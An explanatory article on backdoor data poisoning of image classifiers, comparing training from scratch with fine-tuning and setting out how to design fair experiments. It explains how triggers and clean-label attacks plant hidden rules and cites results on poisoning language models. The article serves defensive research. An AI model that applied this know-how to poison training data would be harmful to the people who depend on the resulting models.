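# Backdoor poisoning of convolutional networks: training from scratch compared with fine-tuning a pretrained model

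## Backdoor poisoning and the ways to train an image classifier

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker alters part of a model's training data so that the model learns a hidden rule. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a particular pattern is present. Most versions target image classifiers, usually convolutional neural networks, which have been a standard design for image recognition since 2012. Developers can train such a network from random starting weights or from weights that someone else has already trained on a large general dataset. This choice may affect how easily a given number of poisoned images can plant a backdoor, which matters to anyone who trains on images from outside sources.

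### One attack from start to finish

Suppose a recycling company wants to use a camera to sort items on a conveyor belt into ten classes, including paper, glass and batteries. It collects 10,000 labeled photographs from outside contributors, and nobody at the company looks at every one. One contributor takes 50 photographs of things other than paper, pastes a small white square into the bottom right corner of each, and submits them with the label "paper".

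During training, a program feeds the photographs to the network in small batches and adjusts the weights after each batch to bring the network's answers closer to the labels. The network learns what paper and batteries look like from the unaltered photographs. The 50 doctored ones produce large errors at first, because a battery labeled "paper" contradicts the rest of the dataset. The network could memorize them one by one, but they all share the white square, so a few weights that detect the square and raise the score for "paper" would remove all 50 errors at once. This shortcut would add almost no error on the unaltered photographs, since they have no white square in that corner.

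The company then tests the network on its own photographs. None contains the square, so the accuracy looks as good as it would have without the attack, and the company installs the system. Later, a battery comes down the belt with a white sticker that appears in the corner of the camera's picture, and the system sends the battery to the paper bin.

The white square is the *trigger* and "paper" is the *target class*. The learned rule that connects them is the *backdoor*. In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to Gu, Liu and colleagues, in *BadNets* (2017). They used a patch much like the white square. In their best-known example, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note makes a network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Other researchers showed in the same year that a trigger can also be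 a pattern blended into the picture.

Gu and colleagues assumed a more powerful attacker than the contributor in the recycling example. In their scenario, a customer hands the whole training job to an untrusted firm, which can poison the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaker attacker who matters for the choice between training methods. The victim gathers data from several outside sources, and the attacker can alter a limited number of images but cannot change the training procedure or the network's design. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker can get this kind of access simply by putting corrupted images on the web and waiting for a data-collecting program to pick them up.

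### What training minimizes, and how to measure the damage

Training searches for the weights that give the smallest total error, or *loss*, over the training set. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a systematic study of what makes triggers work, write the loss on a poisoned dataset as two sums:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(\hat{x}_j),\,\hat{y}_j\big)$$

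Here $F_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's output is from the label. The first sum runs over the $n$ clean images $x_i$ with their true labels $y_i$. The second runs over the $m$ poisoned images $\hat{x}_j$ with the labels $\hat{y}_j$ that the attacker wants them to have. In the recycling example, $n$ is 9,950 and $m$ is 50. The two sums have the same form, and the training program cannot distinguish clean terms from poisoned ones. The number $m$ is the attacker's *poisoning budget*, though studies also state it as a share of the dataset or of the target class.

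Two numbers describe the outcome. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test images, with no trigger, that the network classifies correctly. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq t}\mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x_i))=t\big]$$

In this formula, $t$ is the target class, $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger, $f$ gives the class the trained network predicts, and $N$ is the number of test images whose true class is not $t$. The bracket equals 1 when the network predicts the target class and 0 otherwise. An attacker wants a high ASR with clean accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned network, because a visible drop would reveal the attack.

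Not every study uses exactly this definition. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) leaves out the target class. Abad and colleagues average over a test set in which every image carries the trigger, and their formula does not explicitly exclude the target class. If the target class is included and there are ten classes of equal size, a perfect network with no backdoor would score 10%.

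Even with the exclusion, a clean network can have an ASR above zero, because it sometimes mistakes other classes for the target class. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports that a network trained on entirely clean labels classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, but only 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer. An ASR of 8% would therefore be much stronger evidence of a backdoor for trucks classified as deer than for dogs classified as cats.

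### False labels and true labels

The contributor in the example carried out a *dirty-label* attack, which gives poisoned images a false label. A person who looks at the image can see that the label is wrong. A *clean-label* attack keeps the correct label. To do this, the contributor would paste the square only into real photographs of paper and submit them as paper, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the labels.

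NIST regards the clean-label attacker as the more realistic of the two, because an attacker may be able to supply training examples without controlling their labels. In malware detection, NIST's example, attackers can submit files to a shared analysis service, but antivirus signatures or some other external method determines the labels. Keeping the true label weakens the link the network learns between the trigger and the target class. The network can learn to classify a photograph of paper labeled "paper" without using the square, so, as Yang and colleagues put it, the trigger has to compete with the normal content of the image. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned images for this reason, but the attacker can alter no more images than the target class contains. Some attackers distort the photographs slightly, so that their real content becomes hard to classify and the trigger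 becomes the easier cue. Others use an optimization program to search for a trigger that networks learn readily.

### The parts of the network and three ways to train them

A convolutional network works in two stages. Its convolutional layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features. Each layer slides small grids of weights, known as filters, across its input. A filter covers only a small patch at a time and applies the same weights everywhere, so it responds to a given shape wherever the shape appears. Researchers commonly assume that early layers pick out generic things such as edges and corners, and that later layers combine these into features specific to the task. The final layer, or *head*, then converts the features into one score per class:

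$$z=g(x),\qquad s=Wz$$

The convolutional layers $g$ produce the features $z$. The head multiplies these by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a constant for each class to get the scores $s$. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The head is much smaller than the convolutional layers. In ResNet-18, a widely used small network, $z$ has 512 entries, so a head for ten classes has 5,120 weights and ten constants, while the convolutional layers have about eleven million weights.

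*Training from scratch* sets all of these weights to random values and then learns them from the task's data. It is the least common choice in practice. *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017), a guide for PyTorch users, explains that few people have a large enough dataset for it. The method makes sense for those who do, and it can also make sense when the new pictures look nothing like those used to produce the available pretrained weights. *Bio-inspired fine-tuning for selective transfer learning in image classification* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2026) describes cases of "negative transfer", in which a network that starts from pretrained weights ends up less accurate than one trained from scratch.

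A developer can instead start from a *pretrained model*, a network already trained on another dataset. For photographs, that dataset is often ImageNet, whose most common version has 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The model's head scores that dataset's classes, so the developer replaces it with a new head that has random weights and scores the new classes.

In *frozen-feature training*, also known as linear probing or feature extraction, only the new head is trained, while the convolutional layers stay fixed. This suits small datasets and modest computers. Chilamkurthy's example separates ants from bees with about 120 training images of each, and the frozen version takes roughly half as long as full retraining on an ordinary processor. However, the head can only reweigh the features it receives. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, warns that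 this is often not enough for specialized work such as detecting rare diseases, where developers may have to retrain some or all of the other layers.

*Full fine-tuning* starts from the same pretrained weights but updates every layer. The new head must be trained from scratch, while the other layers usually need only small corrections, so developers often train the two at different speeds. The *Fine-Tuning* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning uses a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten times larger for the head. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, a guide for the Keras software library, recommends training the head alone first, then optionally unfreezing the rest at a very low learning rate. Full fine-tuning suits cases where the new task resembles the old one and there are enough images to adjust millions of weights without overfitting. Davila and colleagues cite earlier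 comparisons in which it did better on related tasks, while frozen features did better when the tasks differed in kind. Those results are hard to reconcile with the medical advice above, so a developer would probably have to try both.

In the backdoor literature, "transfer learning" can mean either of the pretrained methods or something in between. Gu and colleagues, for instance, model a user who freezes the convolutional layers but retrains three fully connected layers after them, rather than just a single head. A backdoor result for "transfer learning" is hard to interpret without knowing which layers the researchers updated.

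### Poisoned data and poisoned models

A backdoor can enter a fine-tuned model through the pretrained weights or through the data for the new task. In the recycling example, the task data is poisoned, and the pretrained weights, if the company uses any, are clean. Comparing fine-tuning with training from scratch is therefore fair, because both networks are trained on the same 50 doctored photographs and differ only in their initial weights.

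The pretrained model may also carry a backdoor before the developer downloads it. Gu and colleagues studied this case too, in which an attacker publishes a compromised network for US traffic signs and a user retrains it on clean pictures of Swedish ones. Training from scratch avoids this danger because there is no downloaded model. But we can't infer from this how either network would react to poison in the company's own photographs. A warning that "pretrained models are vulnerable to backdoors" may refer to a compromised download or to poisoned training photographs.

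### Why intuition points both ways

Clean pretrained weights could plausibly protect against poisoned task data. The pretrained filters were learned from natural photographs, and they probably did not have to distinguish the attacker's pattern. In a digit-recognition network trained on poisoned data, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed only to detect the trigger. Frozen layers cannot learn such filters, so the network's head can use the trigger only if the existing features already change when it appears. Full fine-tuning allows new filters, but with a low learning rate the weights may stay close to their starting values.

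On the other hand, a pretrained network might need fewer poisoned images than one trained from scratch, because pretrained models can learn from few examples, which is why people use them. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark for recognizing infrastructure in satellite images, found that a strong pretrained model with a small labeled dataset beat a randomly initialized network with a large one. The 50 doctored photographs are also a small labeled dataset, and they teach a simple rule. A white square has sharp edges and four corners, which a pretrained network's generic filters already respond to, while a network trained from scratch still has to learn to detect edges.

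Dataset size complicates both arguments, because developers most often use pretrained weights when they have few images, and the same number of poisoned images is then a larger share of the data. Fifty poisoned images are 0.5% of the recycling company's collection but would be about a fifth of the ants and bees images.

The training method also affects what an attacker can know. Many developers start from the same few public models, so an attacker may be able to download the victim's exact starting weights and design the poisoned images around them. Researchers call an attacker who knows the weights a *white-box* attacker, and one who does not a *black-box* attacker. If a company trains from scratch, the attacker has no public starting weights to study, but can still train a similar network and hope that poisoned images that work on it will also work on the company's.

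## Designing a fair comparison

A researcher can isolate the effect of the starting weights by training two networks on the same poisoned dataset, one from random weights and one from pretrained weights, and keeping everything else the same. In practice, developers who use pretrained weights usually also have fewer images, train for less time and adjust the weights in smaller steps, and each of these can change the attack success rate (ASR). If the recycling company measured an ASR of 90% after training from scratch and 40% after fine-tuning in this way, it could not tell whether the pretrained weights or the other differences caused the lower rate.

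### Three ways to state the budget

The budget in the recycling example is 50 photographs. That is 0.5% of the dataset, or 5% of the target class if the ten classes are equally large. A reader who confused the two percentages would misjudge the budget by a factor of ten.

Papers commonly give the poisoning rate as a share of either the whole dataset or the target class. Abad and colleagues use the share of the dataset, and their survey of earlier attacks lists rates from 0.5% to 50%. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses the share of the target class, so its 10% rate is about 2% of its dataset of five kinds of flowers. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) poisons 20% of the target class by default. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, that would be 1,000 images, or 2% of the dataset.

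As the number of classes grows, a fixed percentage of one class becomes a smaller share of the dataset. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) point out that 10% of one class in a 1,000-class problem is 0.01% of the dataset. This matters most for clean-label attackers who can alter only images of the target class. To estimate how many images one attacker might realistically control, the researchers searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. An attacker with a single website would therefore probably struggle to supply 10% of a class.

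If both networks train on the same files, the choice of unit makes no difference to the comparison. The poisoned images should be identical, not just equal in number. *SAGE* (2026), a study of methods for cleaning poisoned datasets, includes an attack that keeps the trigger fixed and selects only which target-class images to poison, because some images contribute more to the attack than others. If each network got its own random set of 50 poisoned photographs, one set might be more effective than the other.

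### How often the network trains on the poison

Two experiments can poison the same share of the data and still differ greatly in how much poison the network processes. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the attacker poisons 25 of 2,500 images when the victim trains a new head on pretrained layers, and 500 of 50,000 when the victim trains from scratch. Both are 1%. But the first kind of training lasts 40 epochs and the second lasts 200, where an epoch is one pass through the dataset. With $m$ poisoned images and $E$ epochs, the number of times a poisoned image passes through the network is

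$$\text{exposures}=m\times E$$

This gives 25 × 40 = 1,000 exposures for the pretrained network and 500 × 200 = 100,000 for the one trained from scratch.

| | New head on pretrained layers | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Poisoned images | 25 | 500 |
| Share of the dataset | 1% | 1% |
| Epochs | 40 | 200 |
| Exposures to poisoned images | 1,000 | 100,000 |
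| Weight updates, in batches of 128 | about 800 | about 78,000 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Batches contain an average of 1.28 poisoned images in both settings, so the poison has a similar weight in each update. But training from scratch uses about a hundred times as many updates and a starting learning rate ten times as high. These differences don't affect the benchmark's intended use, which is ranking attacks within each setting, but they matter if someone compares the two settings and attributes the difference in results to the starting weights.

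The exposure count is only a rough measure. A network that processes ten poisoned images 100 times each could memorize them individually, whereas 1,000 different images have little in common for it to learn except the trigger. It is therefore better to train both networks on the same images for the same number of epochs than to give one network fewer poisoned images and make up the difference with more epochs. A separate test can then show whether longer training changes the result.

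### Number of images or share of the dataset

When two studies use datasets of different sizes, a reader has to decide whether to compare them by the number or the share of poisoned images. To test comparison by share, Schwarzschild and colleagues held the share at 1% while increasing the dataset from 500 images (5 poisoned) to 50,000 (500 poisoned).

One clean-label backdoor attack slightly distorts images of the target class and then adds a small patch. It succeeded in about 6% of trials with 5 poisoned images and 4% with 200, but the rate rose to 30% with 300, 68% with 400 and 92% with 500. The same 1% poisoning rate could therefore produce an attack that almost never works or one that almost always does, depending on the size of the training set.

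The trend varied with the attack and the training setup. The success rate of Convex Polytope, which uses no trigger and aims to make the network misclassify one particular image, fell from 100% to 26% over the same range. When the researchers repeated the test with frozen pretrained layers, the clean-label backdoor's success rate stayed between 1% and 5% at every dataset size. No simple formula can therefore convert results from one dataset size to another.

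The experiment also does not show why the clean-label backdoor improved so much. At a fixed 1% poisoning rate, a larger dataset contains more poisoned images, exposes the network to them more times and makes the network more accurate. Separating these three effects requires holding the number of poisoned images fixed while the clean data grows.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor was supposed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training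 text.

They found much the same when they fine-tuned existing models. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an ASR of 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A curve they fitted to these results implies that the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which is hardly any growth. They caution that small changes to the data or the fitting method can produce a different formula.

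Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained a convolutional network together with a language network to match images to their captions. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, it stayed strong up to about a million images and then weakened. More clean data can therefore weaken an attack if the number of poisoned images is close to the minimum the attack needs.

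This is probably because clean photographs have no white square, so adding more of them does little to counteract the backdoor, and the network still trains on the 50 doctored ones once per epoch. The argument is weaker for clean-label attacks, because more clean photographs of paper could strengthen the cues that compete with the square.

These experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples is usually more informative than their share of the dataset, and that a study should report both along with the dataset's size. They don't establish that only the number matters in the recycling example, because none of them involved an ordinary image classifier trained on labeled images.

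No single dataset size suits both methods. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and got a clean accuracy of 60% from scratch and 80% with pretrained layers. Few developers would use the network trained from scratch, so its ASR matters little in practice. With 50,000 images, training from scratch works well, but developers with that much data have less need for pretrained weights. A good study would compare the two methods at several dataset sizes, using the same images for both at each size.

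### Keeping the training recipe the same

Small changes in the training procedure can have larger effects than most researchers would expect from changing the starting weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced the clean-label backdoor in roughly its original setting, training a narrow ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. The attack succeeded in 86% of trials. They then changed one part of the setting at a time.

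| Change to the original setting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Data normalization and augmentation added | 1% |
| ResNet-18 instead of the narrow ResNet | 80% |
| Maximum change to each pixel halved, from 16 to 8 on a scale of 255 | 10% |
| Patch of 5 × 5 pixels instead of 3 × 3 | 97% |
| Patch of the same size with a different pattern | 2% |

The drop to 1% came from two routine steps. *Normalization* rescales each color channel to a standard range, and *augmentation* randomly crops and flips the images during training. Augmentation probably caused much of the drop, because a flip moves a patch from the bottom right corner to the bottom left, and a crop can remove it. Suppose a researcher used augmentation for a fine-tuned network but not for one trained from scratch, and found ASRs of 1% and 86%. Pretrained weights would appear to give almost complete protection, but they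 might have had no effect.

Differences in image resolution can also distort the comparison. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, while networks pretrained on ImageNet usually take images 224 pixels wide, so researchers often enlarge the small images before fine-tuning. A 3 × 3 patch added before enlargement covers 0.9% of the image, but one added afterwards covers only 0.02%. This difference could determine whether the attack works. Carlini and Terzis, who used images 224 pixels wide, found that a 2 × 2 patch failed and that a 4 × 4 patch was about the smallest that worked. Both networks should therefore receive images of the same size, with the trigger added at the same stage.

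The two networks also need the same architecture in every detail. Many versions of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 have smaller filters in the first layer than the ImageNet version, so two networks with the same name may process a small patch differently. The simplest solution is to load the pretrained network twice and replace the weights in one copy with random values.

A researcher should also check that the pretraining data does not contain the task's own images. Schwarzschild and colleagues found this overlap in the original tests of three attacks on transfer learning. One test used the whole CIFAR-10 training set for pretraining, then used it again with poison added for fine-tuning. In effect, the attacker could poison only the last few epochs of one long training run. A company that fine-tunes public weights on its own photographs is in a different position, because the network was not pretrained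 on clean versions of them.

### Choosing the learning rate

Both networks should have the same settings except for the learning rate. A network with random weights may barely improve at the low rates that suit full fine-tuning, so with a shared rate, at least one network would probably train badly. It is fairer to try several rates for each network and choose the one that gives the best clean accuracy on validation images, which are set aside for such decisions. The researcher should not use the ASR to choose, because a real developer would not know about the trigger.

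The learning rate also affects the backdoor directly. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed to exceed an attack success rate of 80% from 20 to 90. All the runs started from the same pretrained model. If image classifiers behave similarly, a fine-tuned network could resist a backdoor simply because it was trained at a low learning rate.

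A researcher can separate the effects of starting weights and learning rate by training four kinds of network, using random and pretrained weights at both the high and the low learning rate. If the pretrained network has a low ASR only at the low rate, the low ASR is mostly due to the rate. If it has a lower ASR than the randomly initialized network at both rates, the starting weights probably matter. A network that trains badly at one of the rates will have poor clean accuracy, and its ASR should have little influence on the conclusion.

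Someone choosing a method mostly needs the experiment that gives each network its own best settings, because that is how a developer would train it. The experiment with all four combinations helps to explain the result and to predict whether it would hold if the recipe changed.

The number of epochs needs the same care. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their attack aimed to make the network assign each triggered image to the next class in the list. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked on 42% of triggered images after 10 epochs of training ResNet-18 and on 53% after 50 epochs, while clean accuracy rose only from 96% to 97%. Two training procedures can therefore both have good clean accuracy without being equally exposed to a backdoor. It would be sensible to report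 the ASR for every setting whose clean accuracy is close to the best.

Readers have to check the training settings even in a careful study such as that of Yang and colleagues. They train their default from-scratch network, a ResNet-18, with the SGD optimizer, an initial learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images. They train their pretrained networks, a ResNet-50 and two newer designs, with the AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 64. Within each setup, they use the same settings for every attack they compare, as their own question requires. But the pretrained and default results differ from each other in at least five ways: pretraining, architecture, optimizer, learning rate and batch size.

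### Measuring a curve instead of a single point

Even when training is matched, testing only one poisoning budget can hide a real difference between the networks. If the attack is so strong that both reach an ASR near 100%, they will look equally vulnerable (a *ceiling effect*). They will look equally safe if the attack is too weak for either to learn the backdoor (a *floor effect*).

A high poisoning budget can hide differences between networks by pushing their attack success rates close to 100%. In experiments by Cinà and colleagues, after 10 epochs with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 42% of triggered images for ResNet-18 and 72% for the larger ResNet-50. With 15% poisoned, the figures were 88% and 94%. A researcher who had tested only the higher budget might have concluded that the choice of network hardly mattered.

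*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) includes both effects in one experiment. It tested three image triggers on a model that answers questions about pictures and reported the following attack success rates before any defense.

| Share of training data poisoned | BadNets patch | Blended pattern | ISSBA, a nearly invisible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
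| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 100% | 87.5% | 57.0% |
| 10% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 37.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |

The three triggers performed almost the same at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 50%, but differed by more than 40 points at 1% and 10%. The nearly invisible pattern also did worse at 10% than at 1%, which is odd because more poison should normally help. The most likely reason is random variation between training runs, in which case the exact numbers in the middle rows are also somewhat uncertain.

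A budget that is too low can also make an attack look inherently weak. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for similar models, retested the image triggers that had performed poorly with 1% of the data poisoned. At about 5%, all of them achieved a consistently high ASR.

The remedy is to measure the ASR at many budgets, including zero, and plot a curve for each network. For the recycling company, a reasonable series might be 0, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 poisoned photographs. The researcher can then compare how many poisoned photographs it takes to reach an ASR of 50% on each network. If the pretrained network takes 20 and the one trained from scratch takes 80, the pretrained one is four times as easy to poison by this measure, even if both reach 100% with 160. This comparison is also more useful than a difference in ASR at one budget, because it shows how much effort the attacker needs.

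Near the threshold, the budgets may have to be close together. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of small add-on modules for language models, measured an ASR of 1.7% with no poisoned examples, 1.7% with 10, and 100% with 25, using one training run for each. With single runs, the researchers could not tell whether the ASR jumps suddenly somewhere between 10 and 25 or rises gradually on average while individual runs vary widely, so they followed up with more closely spaced budgets and several runs at each.

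### Baselines and repeated runs

The zero-poison point on the curve is particularly important when the two networks differ in accuracy. In the test with 2,500 images, ResNet-18 misclassified about 40% of clean images when trained from scratch and 20% with pretrained layers. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the first network would assign about 4.5% of images from other classes to the target class even without a backdoor, and the second about 2.2%. The baseline could be much higher for some classes, as with the triggered dogs that a clean network mistook for cats. A researcher should therefore train a clean version of each network, test it on the same triggered images, and report the result next to the poisoned version's ASR.

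Training also uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the images and often select which images to poison. A number called the *seed* determines all of these random numbers, so a researcher can repeat the experiment with different seeds to see how much the result varies.

The attack success rate (ASR) of strong attacks may vary little between runs. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, using five seeds. For three of the four attacks it tested, the ASR varied by less than half a percentage point across seeds. Changing the target class altered the ASR by less than one point for all four. However, 5% of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, which is probably enough to bring these attacks near their maximum ASR and leave little room for variation.

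Results vary more between runs when a network can only just learn the backdoor. Carlini and Terzis measured how similar a network's representations of two unrelated images are once both carry the trigger, on a scale where a score near zero means that the trigger has no effect. In the same experiment, a model with 5 million weights sometimes scored 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, while a model with 30 million weights always scored between 5.1 and 5.9. Researchers therefore need the most repeated runs in the middle of the curve, where differences between starting weights should be easiest to detect.

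The target class can also matter. Schwarzschild and colleagues reran two triggerless attacks on the class pairs that the attacks' inventors had used. The first attack succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair, compared with 92% on randomly chosen pairs. For the second, the rates were 83% and 88%. These differences are modest and may not carry over to backdoors, but rotating the target class between runs is easy.

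Khan and Abusaqer train a clean baseline for every combination of dataset and model, which is good practice. However, they use one fixed seed, one target class and poisoning budgets of 5%, 10% and 20%. Their experiment can show that a backdoor works but would be poorly suited to detecting a moderate difference between two networks.

A new seed gives a network trained from scratch completely new starting weights, but it gives a fine-tuned network only a new head and a new order of images, because the pretrained layers always start the same. Results for the fine-tuned network may look more consistent for this reason alone, and they might not hold for another set of pretrained weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues addressed this in their reproductions of earlier attacks by pretraining ten copies of each network and picking one at random for each trial.

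### Working out the uncertainty

In most of their experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials. Each trial used a newly trained victim and a random choice of target, and it either succeeded or failed. For a success rate $\hat p$ in $N$ trials, they calculate the *standard error*, a measure of how far the observed rate is likely to be from the true one:

$$\mathcal{E}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

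The clean-label backdoor succeeded in 86 of 100 trials in its original setting, so

$$\mathcal{E}=\sqrt{\frac{0.86\times 0.14}{100}}\approx 0.035$$

The result is 86%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. An interval of one standard error on each side contains the true rate only about two times in three. The more usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from roughly 79% to 93%.

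The formula becomes unreliable for very high or low success rates. For one success in 100 trials, it gives a standard error of 1 point, and for no successes it gives zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the attack never works. When there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, Schwarzschild and colleagues set $\hat p$ to 1/2 in the formula, which gives the largest possible standard error, or 5 points for 100 trials. Even with this cautious rule, the drop from 86% to 1% is far too large to be due to chance.

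Smaller differences are much harder to establish. Suppose an attack succeeds in 40 of 100 trials against a network trained from scratch and in 30 of 100 against a fine-tuned one. The standard errors are 4.9 and 4.6 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\sqrt{4.9^2+4.6^2}\approx 6.7$$

The 95% interval for the difference is 10 plus or minus 13 points, so the fine-tuned network could be safer, equally vulnerable or slightly more vulnerable. The researcher would need about 350 trials for each network to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

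Most backdoor studies train far fewer networks and test each one on thousands of triggered images. If $N$ is the number of images, the standard error reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. With 9,000 images, it would be at most about half a point, even if the same recipe with another seed would produce a very different network.

The variation between networks gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. If five training runs produced ASRs of 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%, the average would be 50% and the standard deviation 23.7 points. Dividing by the square root of five gives a standard error of 10.6 points, about twenty times the figure based on 9,000 images. With only five runs, the 95% interval would extend almost 30 points in each direction.

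A researcher can often narrow the interval without extra training runs by pairing the runs. Both networks in a pair use the same poisoned images, target class and order of training images, and the researcher analyzes the difference between their ASRs. An unusually effective set of poisoned images will tend to raise both ASRs, so much of its effect will cancel out in the difference.

### A checklist for reading a study

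1. Did both networks train on the same images, including the same poisoned ones? If not, convert both budgets to numbers of images and multiply by the epochs.
2. Were the task's images also in the pretraining data?
3. Did both networks have the same architecture, image size, normalization and augmentation, and did the trigger cover the same share of the image?
4. Which layers did the researchers update, and did they choose each network's learning rate by its clean accuracy?
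5. Did they test several budgets, including some where the ASR was well away from both 0% and 100%?
6. What was the ASR of an unpoisoned version of each network?
7. How many seeds, target classes and sets of pretrained weights did they try?
8. Is the difference larger than the uncertainty calculated from separate training runs?

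## Training a new head on frozen pretrained layers

A head on frozen layers can learn the backdoor only if the white square already changes the pretrained features. The change must also be similar across photographs and large enough to stand out from the ordinary differences between them. This assumes that the pretrained layers are clean, since freezing them would preserve any backdoor they already contain.

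### How many poisoned images a fixed feature requires

A small illustrative model with invented numbers makes this more precise. Suppose the recycling company's head already gives a "paper" score of 1 to paper and 0 to everything else on $n$ clean photographs, and a photograph counts as paper if its score is above 1/2. A contributor then adds $m$ photographs of other objects, each with the white square and the label "paper". The square raises one feature by $t$. On clean photographs, this feature is unrelated to the material and varies around zero with standard deviation $s$.

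If training holds the other weights fixed and puts a weight $w$ on this feature, the total squared error is

$$E(w)=n s^2w^2+m(1-wt)^2$$

The term $ns^2w^2$ is the cost of using the feature, which adds noise to scores that were correct. The term $m(1-wt)^2$ is the error on the poisoned photographs, whose score is $wt$ but should be 1 according to their labels. Least squares picks the $w$ with the smallest total error, and a triggered photograph then gets the score

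$$wt=\frac{mt^2}{ns^2+mt^2}$$

This is above 1/2 only if $mt^2>ns^2$. With 2,500 clean photographs and $s=0.1$, the thresholds are as follows.

| Shift caused by the trigger ($t$) | Poisoned photographs at the threshold | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 625 | 20% |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of poisoned photographs the attacker needs. The formula ignores the feature's variation among the poisoned photographs. Including it barely changes the first two thresholds but raises the last to about 833. It also means that if the shift is no larger than $s$, the classification of a typical triggered photograph never flips, however many photographs the attacker poisons.

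The shift has to be consistent as well as large. Suppose the square raises the feature by 1 in half the photographs and has no effect in the other half. The threshold for the affected half doubles from 25 to 50, and the unaffected photographs never flip, so the ASR cannot go much above 50%.

A trigger that hardly affects any single feature can still be usable, because a real head uses hundreds or thousands of features and the trigger may shift many of them a little. If ten independent features each shifted by 0.2, the head could combine them, and the threshold would fall from 625 to about 63.

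In this model, doubling the clean data doubles the threshold, so the share of poisoned images matters more than their number. In the experiments on language models and image-caption models, the number mattered more. One possible reason is that a network that can change all its layers, unlike a head on frozen layers, can build a feature that responds to the trigger and almost nothing else. This makes $s$ close to zero, so extra clean images barely raise the threshold. However, real heads usually minimize cross-entropy instead of squared error, and cross-entropy gives little weight to clean images that the head already classifies confidently. The benchmark test with frozen layers doesn't show whether share or number matters more, because its clean-label backdoor almost never worked at any dataset size.

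### Published theory and the choice of head

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, derived a matching formula for a linear model that learns all of its weights at once from random data. Their features have a standard deviation of 1, and their labels are −1 and +1. Without regularization (a penalty on large weights), the average output for a triggered point approaches

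$$\mu_0=\frac{2\alpha^2\theta}{1+\alpha^2\theta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger and $\theta$ is the poisoned share of the data. This is twice the score in the illustration, with $t=\alpha$, $s=1$ and $m/n=\theta$, because their labels are two units apart instead of one.

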